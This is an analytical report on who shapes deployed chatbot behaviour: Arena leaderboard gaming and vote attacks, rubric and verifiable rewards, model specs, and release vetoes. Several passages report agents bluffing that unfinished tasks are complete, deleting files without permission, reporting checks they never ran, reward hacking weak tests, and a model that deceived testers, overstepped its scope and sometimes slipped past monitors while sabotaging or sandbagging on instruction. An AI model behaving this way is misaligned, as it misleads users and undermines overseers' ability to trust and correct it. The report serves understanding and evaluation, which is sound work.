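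Under the You-Rank-We-Rank method, each company ranks its own models. The leaderboard then calculates Bradley–Terry scores as usual. Where the scores contradict a company's ranking, the models involved all get the lowest score among them.

Say a company enters two identical models, A and B, and lists A first. If A scores 1310 and B scores 1290, both keep their scores. If A scores 1290 and B scores 1310, both get 1290. Either way, the company's best score is A's, the same as if it had entered A alone. The company has to commit to the order before it sees the votes. Otherwise it could list first whichever copy happened to score higher.

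The protection isn't perfect, because an extra entry slightly changes the competition for everyone. Hays and colleagues prove that the most a company can gain is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of votes on each pair of models, so four times as many votes halve the limit. If companies rank their own models honestly, the method also makes the whole ranking more accurate, because companies usually know something about which ones are better.

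The proof assumes that every entry appears in the public ranking, so it doesn't cover a company that tests 27 variants in private and enters only one. To address this, Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every private score and limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy still allowed companies to test several variants in private.

### Training on Arena's prompts and votes

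Companies can also train on what Arena's visitors write. A company that hosts its own model for the site sees every prompt sent to it, while developers whose models were hosted by others could request only 20% of the data involving their models. Entering more models also brings in more data. Singh and colleagues more than tripled the share of prompts they collected when they went from one private variant to three.

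*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested the value of Arena data by fine-tuning a model several times with the same amount of training but different shares of that data. Raising the share from zero to 70% more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-Hard but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. The model seems to have learned to suit Arena rather than improved in general. Arena's objection is fair, though, because a language model judged the Arena-Hard answers, and model judges have their own biases.

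Arena has since supplied evidence from human voters, though for images. In October 2026, it reported training image generators on 5 million of its pairwise votes, combined with rewards based on written rubrics. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live ranking. The rubrics may account for some of the rise, but the result is strong evidence that training on Arena votes can help a model win more of them.

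### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers with many emoji. The version people could download was different and terser. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the tested model to appeal to voters. When Arena added the downloadable version to the ranking, it came 32nd.

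Choosing the best of 27 equally good candidates would gain about 22 points, or seven places at the spacing Hays and colleagues found, so luck can't account for a gap of 30 places. Meta's tuning must have affected how people voted. Style was probably a large part of this, since the experimental model did worse when Arena adjusted for tone and emoji.

It is uncertain how large a part style played, because the two versions may also have differed in accuracy or completeness. A fair test of style would have changed nothing else. The released model's 32nd place also does not prove that it was worse at coding or reasoning, since voters may have preferred the other version's answers for their chattier tone.

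The episode is also weak evidence that Arena changed a product people use. Meta built one model for Arena's voters and gave developers another, so anyone who picked Maverick for its rank did not get the model that was ranked. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public.

### Careless and hostile votes

Some Arena votes carry very little information. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues consider these choices arbitrary. Some may reflect a real preference for a warmer greeting, but that is no measure of whether a chatbot can answer a question.

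Zhao, Rush and Goyal tested how much bad votes could distort a ranking by replacing 10% of 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models with random choices. Of the three models they followed, one rose from 39th to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one stayed 21st.

Random votes don't favor any model, so these changes must have come from chance, which matters most when models are close and have few votes. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles. Arena now has far more votes, so careless voting should cause less trouble.

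Hostile votes are more dangerous because they all shift the ranking in the same direction. When Zhao, Rush and Goyal assigned 10% of the votes to a chosen model, each of the three models they tested rose at least four places, and one rose about ten.

The attacker first has to recognize the model behind an anonymous answer. A developer can do this by checking how many of the answer's words its own model would have been likely to choose. This method identified 91% to 100% of the target models' answers and wrongly flagged 10% to 13% of the others. In October 2024, the team also wrote a program that got past the live site's bot detection and submitted 100 prompts and votes, voting only for ties to avoid affecting the ranking. Arena's defenses may have improved since then.

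Bad votes are hard to filter out afterwards because honest people disagree so much. Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and organization, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was never above 0.27 and was sometimes below zero. A hostile voter could avoid detection by asking open-ended questions like these.

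When two leaders are nearly tied, very few votes can decide which comes first. If a model has 3,000 votes, half of them wins, and leads by one point, removing nine of those wins would erase its lead. That is a good reason to treat models a point or two apart as tied. It isn't a sign that the site's scores are generally wrong, because removing nine votes at random would hardly matter.

### Arena becomes a business

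Arena had about 3 million votes in April 2025, according to Contrary Research, and 82 million by June 2026, according to Sacra, another firm that researches private companies. It remains free for visitors and earns its income from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform, based on visitors' feedback.

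Arena's annualized revenue grew from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June, when Constantin (2026) covered the milestone in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. On October 8, Arena announced it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the investment, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

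In an earlier LMArena funding announcement, a partner at Lightspeed called Arena's data "an indispensable ingredient to how frontier labs improve their products". He was promoting his own investment, but Arena's sales support his claim to some extent, since companies wouldn't pay $100 million a year for results they ignored. Arena charges by use, so it earns more when companies run more tests, which gives it a financial reason to resist the limit on private variants that Singh and colleagues recommend.

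Arena's critics also have commercial interests. Cohere competes for places on the leaderboard, and Surge AI, which sells expert labeling, would gain if companies trusted crowds less. Their arguments may still be right, but figures that outsiders can check, such as the counts of private variants, deserve the most weight.

### Ranking agents without pairwise votes

In 2026 Arena began ranking agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A visitor can't easily compare two agents that have each spent an hour building a website, so this ranking doesn't use pairwise votes. Instead, Arena randomly assigns a model to each session and records what happens.

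In its simplest form, the score for model $m$ is

$$\tau_m = \bar{Y}_m - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{Y}_k,$$

where $\bar{Y}_m$ is the average outcome of the sessions that got model $m$, and $K$ is the number of models. Random assignment means that no model systematically gets the harder tasks. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight.

At launch, Arena averaged five outcomes. Three depended on the user: whether they marked the task as a success, whether they praised the agent more than they complained, and whether they accepted its corrections. The computer recorded the other two: how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist. User approval therefore still made up most of the score, though users were now judging work they had asked for and might use.

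Arena revised the method in November. Its *Coding Index* (2026), dated November 22, covers 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points overall, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was narrowly ahead on completing tasks. The top model can therefore depend on which outcome is measured, even when the users and sessions are the same.

Scoring agents by user approval can reward deception. Arena noticed that agents sometimes present an unfinished job as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may well mark the task as a success, and that raises the agent's score.

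### Measuring unauthorized actions and false claims

The Arena Alignment Index came out with the October funding news. It measures whether an agent does things the user didn't ask for, misattributes statements or facts, or falsely claims to have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Arena argues that fixed tests stop working once a model can tell it is being tested, so the index uses sessions in which people were doing their own work.

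The first edition compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. Arena found that newer generations generally did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not run. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Anthropic's models did much better in the coding ranking six weeks later, although the two rankings may not cover the same version of Fable.

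On December 3, 2026, Arena published a safety ranking that did not use user votes. Its staff took 735 dangerous requests, covering hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. They ran 15 open-weight models as agents in a computer system cut off from the internet, gave them each request five times, and had other models judge whether the agents had helped. This account comes from 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026).

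The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. When requests were repeated, 28.8% succeeded at least once in five attempts. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply. The ranking is a preview and leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

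Arena's safety ranking rests on expert judgment in the sense that the company's own staff decided which requests a model should refuse. Voters in Arena's original text ranking tend to punish refusals, including some that a safety tester would want. A developer who cares about both rankings now has a reason not to give voters everything they like, but the safety ranking is too new to have changed any model yet.

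## Who decides how a deployed model behaves?

Company staff make the final decisions about almost everything a deployed model does, because they choose what to train on and which candidate to release. Within the limits they set, ordinary users seem to have the most influence over tone and formatting. Specialists and automatic checks matter more for accuracy, and safety testers can stop a launch. Companies don't publish how much weight they give each signal when training their current models, so any ranking of influence is partly inference.

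### The written rules

OpenAI published the first draft of its model specification in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how staff write and revise it. Any employee can comment or propose a change. Dozens have contributed text, and many more give feedback from research, product, safety, legal, communications and other departments. A group drawn from across the company approves the final version. Users have less direct influence, but their complaints are one common reason for a revision, along with problems staff find in testing, changes in safety policy, and new products.

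OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override the ban on helping to make a bomb. Truthfulness is a default that a user can set aside, but only by asking explicitly, for instance for a one-sided argument. Tone and style are looser defaults, which the model can adjust to suit the way someone writes. A user therefore has a lot of control over the tone and style of their own chat, but a request for blunt answers changes only that conversation. Mass user preference, collected through millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can change the model's default behavior for everyone.

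The Model Spec also gives examples of hard cases, including one in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan, while the disapproved one starts with ethical questions about the business. A public health doctor might well prefer the second answer. OpenAI's staff chose the first because they value intellectual freedom and want the model to assume good intentions, which is a value judgment that medical training can't settle.

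Writing a rule down doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and uses different methods to teach different behaviors. One method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers. Staff then test models against the Spec with a set of scenarios. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach the opposite, as it did when GPT-4o became sycophantic despite a rule against it.

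Outsiders can't easily check some of the commitments. OpenAI promises to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone has to judge which hours of use are beneficial, because figures for return visits don't measure that. In October 2025, ChatGPT's head set a target of 5% more daily users, which is compatible with pursuing either user benefit or revenue and time-on-site.

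Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is a constitution for Claude, which it rewrote and published in January 2026. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was the main author, and Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Unlike the Model Spec, which OpenAI writes mainly for people, the constitution is written mainly for Claude. It also has more explanation of reasons and fewer fixed rules.

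A document like this can take the place of a rater. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the one that fits the principle better. These choices train a reward model, as an annotator's would. Whoever wrote the principle therefore influences a vast number of comparisons they never see. The original version used people's comparisons to teach the model to be helpful and the model's own to teach it to be harmless. Anthropic now also has Claude use the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible answers.

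### Asking a chosen public

Thumbs ratings and arena votes come from whoever happens to click. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that instead recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

Participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, scored rubric items, and wrote rubric items of their own. Three answers represented different realistic opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

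OpenAI compared these rankings with its written rules by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. (If that figure counts pairs of answers, guessing would produce 50% agreement.) Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

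The 80% figure may overstate public agreement with the Spec. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have ranked popular answers higher wherever the Spec was vague. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and different prompts could have produced more or less agreement.

Turning the rankings into rules took several more steps, and the participants had no part in most of them. In one approach, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept the drafts that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated approach missed. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect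 sign of suicidal intent.

Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some as clarifications or changes of principle for the next version of the Spec, deferring others, and rejecting some on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI had said that changes to higher-authority rules would be less likely to succeed. Reviewers also considered risks that participants hadn't been in a position to weigh. For example, someone can like a single piece of persuasive political writing without considering what happens when a chatbot produces millions of them, or approve of an erotic story without considering how to keep it from children.

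These are fair reasons for caution, but they left the final decision with the company. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the new wording matched what they had meant. The exercise let a broader public raise objections, but not vote on the changes, and its sample was probably closer to ChatGPT's users than Arena's sample, which includes many programmers.

### How physicians' judgment becomes a score

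A model specification is too general to settle what a good answer about stroke symptoms contains, but companies can have specialists spell this out in rubrics. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large example. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 realistic conversations, some generated by models and some written by people trying to make a model make mistakes. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026).

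Each criterion describes something an answer might contain and carries a number of points, negative if the content is undesirable. A language model reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, including negative ones}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}.$$

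Suppose a user writes that their father's face is drooping and his speech is slurred. The example below uses HealthBench's arithmetic, but its criteria and answers are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call emergency services immediately | 10 | Met | Met |
| Says to note when the symptoms began | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that these can be signs of a stroke | 3 | Met | Met |
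| Is short and easy to follow | 2 | Met | Met |
| Suggests giving aspirin while waiting | −6 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 15/20 = 75% | 14/20 = 70% |

Some strokes are caused by bleeding, which aspirin can make worse, so answer B could do serious harm. It still scores only five points below A, because mentioning the time of onset nearly makes up for the bad advice. The physician who sets the points decides how much a useful detail can offset bad advice. *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark for Chinese medical models, is stricter and requires an answer to meet enough of the criteria together to pass a threshold.

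Rubric scores can differ a lot from popularity. Users protested the removal of GPT-4o, even though it scored 32.0% on HealthBench to o3's 59.8%, according to OpenAI's documentation for its gpt-oss models. On a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated, GPT-4o scored 88.7% and o3 scored 92.8%. This suggests that GPT-4o usually got the widely accepted essentials right and lost most of its points on more detailed criteria written for particular conversations.

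### How far the physicians agreed

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 of the physicians. Each case paired one answer with one criterion and was usually judged by two physicians. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Because the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, kappa is only about 0.4. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists reading breast biopsies also showed limited agreement, matching the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% on borderline cases.

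Hiring different physicians would probably not reduce the disagreement much. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

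Better information might reduce disagreement among physicians a little. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher than usual when the medical question itself was unsettled. Physicians could apparently agree that an answer handled medical uncertainty well, but they disagreed on how to judge advice to a patient whose age or history they didn't know. The user often has this information. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

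These figures cover 34 criteria that OpenAI applied across many conversations. Each of the tens of thousands of other criteria applies to only one conversation. Physicians might agree more about those because they are more specific, or less because fewer people have checked them.

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as a grader, agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. Its grades are a reasonable substitute for another physician's, but not for a correct answer, because the grader has to pick a side even when the physicians split evenly.

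### From a score to a reward

Once a model can do the grading, its score can take the place of the reward model's in training. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the chatbot writes several answers to the same question, and the adjustment for answer $i$ depends on

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\mathrm{sd}(s)},$$

where $s_i$ is its score, $\bar{s}$ is the average for the group, and $\mathrm{sd}(s)$ is the standard deviation. If four answers score 70%, 50%, 50% and 30%, the values are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training reinforces the first answer, discourages the last, and has no reason to change the other two.

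*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used HealthBench in roughly this way. The researchers trained four small Qwen3 models on 4,000 of the conversations, had a larger Qwen3 model grade their answers, and kept the other 1,000 for testing. A physician who writes eleven criteria for a question once can thus influence every answer a chatbot drafts to it in training, while an annotator's vote covers only the two answers they read.

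But experts may not have to write all the criteria. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model wrote its own rubrics, and training on them worked about as well as training on the physicians' rubrics for two of the three models tested. For all three, it worked better than asking a judge for an overall verdict. If this holds more widely, companies might need specialists less to write criteria and more to check that they are sound.

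Like thumbs ratings, rubric rewards can be flawed training signals, since a medical chatbot can learn to satisfy the grader without helping the patient. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which a grader marks a criterion as met although the answer lacks the required information or action. Adding explicit checks for the missing content improved results on medical tasks.

Rubrics may also favor length. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, about 76% of HealthBench's criteria require something to be present and 22.5% require something to be absent. An answer that covers as many points as possible will meet more of the first kind and, if written carefully, break few of the second. HealthBench Professional, a later version that uses clinicians' own queries, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Arena, which uses votes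 from ordinary users, had to make a similar adjustment.

OpenAI publishes HealthBench scores but doesn't disclose whether it trains ChatGPT on rubric scores like these. The closest confirmed case is its work on mental health conversations, where it used guides written with clinicians to help teach the model and test it. The leading companies probably use specialists' rubrics in training, given how much published research does, but this is a guess.

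### When a program checks the answer

In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a judge for each answer. A program compares the final number with a known solution, runs the code against tests, or checks a proof line by line. The reward is typically 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed publicly how far this kind of training can improve a model's reasoning.

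The Reno question from the beginning has a known answer, so a program could check replies to it. The short reply would score 1 and the friendly three-paragraph reply 0, however many people preferred it. A rude reply that named Reno would also score 1. This kind of training rewards correctness but not manner, so developers still need another signal for how the model should talk.

People still influence the outcome by choosing the problems. With the GRPO formula, the model learns nothing from a group of answers if all of them pass or all of them fail, because every score equals the average. Eight attempts at a problem the model solves half the time will almost always include both a success and a failure, but if it solves the problem 1% of the time, they will include a success only about 8% of the time. Engineers therefore have to find problems that the model solves some of the time, and it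 improves most in the subjects where they look for them.

People also write the tests, and a chatbot can learn to pass a weak test without doing the job. Wen and colleagues trained a programming model that did this.

Reinforcement learning has already replaced some of the written guidance in OpenAI's Model Spec. The Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering problems that required calculation, but OpenAI says its models now learn to do this in training. It doesn't expect the same for ethical questions, where even a more intelligent model has no agreed answer to check itself against.

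Some newer tests combine programs with specialists' criteria. PhysicianBench gives an AI agent 100 cases in electronic health records, across 21 specialties. For some of its 670 checkpoints, a program checks whether the record is in the right final state. For others, a grader applies a rubric to the agent's reasoning and notes. This division seems sensible, since a program can confirm that an agent ordered a blood test but not that the test was a good idea.

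Other AI models are also doing more of the supervision. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. When models supervise training, users and experts influence the new model partly through what the supervising models learned from earlier votes, ratings and rubrics. This makes it even harder to trace a behavior to either group.

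### Who can stop a release?

Users can reject a model after launch, but only people inside a company, and increasingly governments, can stop it from launching. In its May 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI acknowledged that it had used tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches, and promised to change this. A year later, the company had gone further by putting GPT-6 Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block the model before employees started using it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

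GPT-6.1 Astra then failed to meet the standard. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, but researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

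*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes expectations that the model would be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Many users would probably have liked it, but thumbs ratings and A/B tests are weak protection against an agent that deceives the people rating it. This is a good reason to give testers a veto.

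The decision went the opposite way from the GPT-4o launch of April 2025, when OpenAI let users' approval outweigh its testers' unease. The later testers had specific faults and test results to report, rather than a feeling that something was off. The possible damage was also greater, because GPT-6.1 Astra would have taken actions on people's computers. The two decisions therefore don't establish that experts now outrank users at OpenAI, since a company might well block a model for deception and still release one that is slightly too flattering.

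A worrying test result does not always stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers instructed Astra to hide poor performance or carry out sabotage, it could sometimes get past the monitors. OpenAI weighed this against evidence that Astra stayed within its authorized scope more reliably and, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. Testers supplied the evidence on both sides, and the company decided how much each piece counted.

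On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet do this as rigorously as the aviation or nuclear industries. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company said the stricter requirements were slowing its releases. These early checks give safety staff a say before any ordinary user has tried the model.

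Governments have also begun to take part. In June 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the US government review models before release under a voluntary executive order, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, the Trump administration asked the company later that month to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with the government approving access one customer at a time.

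Laws have also given more force to companies' own promises. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks after a 2024 international summit in Seoul, and that new legislation increasingly treats such documents as a way to hold companies accountable. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California and European Union requirements. Company staff still write these frameworks, but they can't drop a commitment as freely as they can change a line about tone.

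### Which group has the most influence over what?

The second column of this table is inferred from companies' documents, published experiments and news reports. The last column rates the evidence for each inference.

| Behavior | Who probably has the most influence | Main channel | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Ordinary users, within limits set by model designers | Thumbs ratings, pairwise votes, A/B tests | Fairly strong: experiments and the GPT-4o case show that user signals change tone, but the current weights are secret |
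| Length and format | Users and paid annotators, with corrections by staff | Reward models, choice among candidates | Moderate: voters' tastes are well measured, but their effect on released models is mostly inferred |
| Factual accuracy in mathematics and code | Engineers who choose the problems and tests | Automatic checks used as rewards | Strong for the method, weaker for how much each company relies on it |
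| Factual accuracy elsewhere | Specialists and company staff | Rubrics, expert-written answers, evaluations | Weak to moderate: rubric rewards work in research, but companies disclose little about their use |
| Refusals | Company staff | Model specification, safety training | Moderate: the rules are public, but users' complaints also lead to changes |
| Severe risks | Safety testers and executives, sometimes governments | Power to block or limit a release | Strong that they can block a model, with few public cases to show how often they do |

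The evidence is strongest for tone because Han and colleagues ran a controlled test with the heart emoji at Meta. But the team chose how much weight to give the hearts, and different staff could have set it to zero. Users therefore do influence tone, but the company decides how far it shifts toward their tastes.

Voters and safety testers disagree most clearly about refusals, and the written rules mostly reflect the testers' judgment where the danger is serious. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because many refusals satisfy neither group. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also trained the model to apply stricter limits to users it had flagged as high-risk, so one person's past behavior can change what the chatbot will do for them without affecting anyone else.

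The table may understate users' influence, because users also affect the model through the decisions of company staff. An executive who sets a target for daily users, or a designer who shortens answers after reading complaints, is responding to users. Specialists have much less effect on a company's revenue, and their influence depends more on whether someone has given them a rubric to write or a launch to approve.

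## Can user preference and expert judgment be combined?

Companies already combine user preference with expert judgment, but there is no formula for how much accuracy or safety to give up for popularity. Someone has to choose a weight or a minimum standard, and someone has to choose the experts. The most promising arrangement lets users decide on tone and format while experts apply a fixed standard to facts and safety, although people disagree about which choices are matters of tone and which are matters of fact.

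### A weighted sum or an expert minimum

Suppose a company has scored two answers from 0 to 1.

| | Users' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.7 |

One way to choose is a weighted sum. If users get weight $w$ and experts get the rest, the totals are

$$A: 0.8w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.5w, \qquad B: 0.6w + 0.7(1-w) = 0.7 - 0.1w.$$

Answer A scores higher than B when $w$, the weight on users, is above two thirds. At 60%, B scores 0.64 and A scores 0.60. At 70%, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.63.

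The other basic design sets a minimum expert score. The company discards every answer that experts score below 0.5, then picks the remaining answer users like best. Only B qualifies, so it wins however the company weights user and expert scores, even if users give A a perfect score.

In a weighted sum, enough popularity can outweigh any expert objection. The effect of the weights also depends on the scoring scales. If the experts had marked the same answers out of 2, users would need 80% of the weight before A won. A floor avoids both problems, but how far an answer scores above it makes no difference. A third answer with 0.61 from users and 0.5 from experts would beat B, although users like it barely more and experts like it much less. It is probably best to use a floor for serious errors and harms, and a weighted sum to choose among the answers that pass.

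Han and colleagues used a weighted sum of rewards when they trained Meta's assistant on predicted hearts. Besides the loss of helpfulness described earlier, the safety score fell in both versions that rewarded hearts. Training for hearts could produce a chatbot that kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart predictor sometimes scored proper refusals lower, and filtering unsafe examples out of its training data hardly helped. The team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, which is possible with a weighted sum but not guaranteed.

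### Training a chatbot to meet a floor

A floor can also go into the training objective. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, analyze a version for two groups of people, one of which gets a guaranteed minimum. With users and experts in those roles, the problem is to find the chatbot $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{user}}] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{expert}}] \ge c,$$

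where $c$ is the floor. The solution has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, with an extra term for the experts:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{user}}(x,y) + \lambda\, r_{\text{expert}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Training raises the weight $\lambda$ until the chatbot meets the floor. This is again a weighted sum, but the company chooses the floor rather than the weight.

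The floor holds only on average, so a chatbot can meet it and still sometimes give A. A chatbot that gives A half the time and B half the time averages exactly 0.5 with experts and 0.7 with users. Users prefer that mixture to B alone, so training would produce it if the starting chatbot gave both answers equally often. The required $\lambda$ is 0.5, which gives users two thirds of the total weight, the tipping point found above. A company that never wants anyone to receive A has to check each answer separately.

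Pairwise votes also show only the differences between scores, so a minimum score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning. Latham and Moharrami point out that a company could instead require a set improvement over the starting chatbot. Rubrics are another solution because their points have a stated meaning.

Researchers have used constraints like this for safety. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which trains one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, then maximizes helpfulness while capping the average harm. A later method requires high confidence that the chatbot stays under the cap.

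### Giving reliable judges more weight

So far every expert has counted equally, and so has every user. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, propose estimating each judge's reliability from the votes themselves. They add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)\big).$$

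Here $s_i$ is the strength of chatbot $i$, and $\gamma_k$ is the reliability of judge $k$, meaning how sharply the judge distinguishes strong chatbots from weak ones. If two chatbots are one point apart, a judge with $\gamma = 2$ picks the stronger one 88% of the time, a judge with $\gamma = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time, and a judge with $\gamma = 0$ is guessing. A computer finds the strengths and reliabilities that make the recorded choices most probable, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

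Xu and colleagues had ten language models judge answers from 20 early chatbots on Arena. The rank correlation with human votes was 0.9955 when they estimated each judge's reliability and 0.9699 when they treated all judges alike. Estimating reliability moved GPT-4 from third to first, but it scored 0.728 to Claude-v1's 0.725, and both scores had wide margins of error. In simulations that ignored differences between judges, the margins of error became more misleading as votes accumulated because they shrank around the wrong scores.

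The researchers suggest the method could also suit panels of human experts, but they tested it only on language models. Applying it to a mixture of users and experts would be riskier, because it measures agreement with the ranking that best explains everyone's votes.

If nine raters consistently prefer a friendly chatbot that wrongly puts Los Angeles further west than Reno, and one geographer consistently prefers an accurate one, the calculation would rank the friendly chatbot first and give the nine raters high reliability. It would give the geographer a reliability near zero, as if they had been guessing.

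The mathematics can't correct this, because reversing the sign of every strength and every reliability leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The votes would fit equally well if all the judges preferred worse chatbots. Xu and colleagues exclude that possibility by requiring every reliability $\gamma$ to be positive. This is reasonable when most judges are competent, but it assumes that the judges prefer better chatbots, which a company would want to check.

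### How much is agreement worth?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes as judges. They estimate that $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ provide as much statistical information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. Their main panel consisted of five small models, each asked in two ways. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above five.

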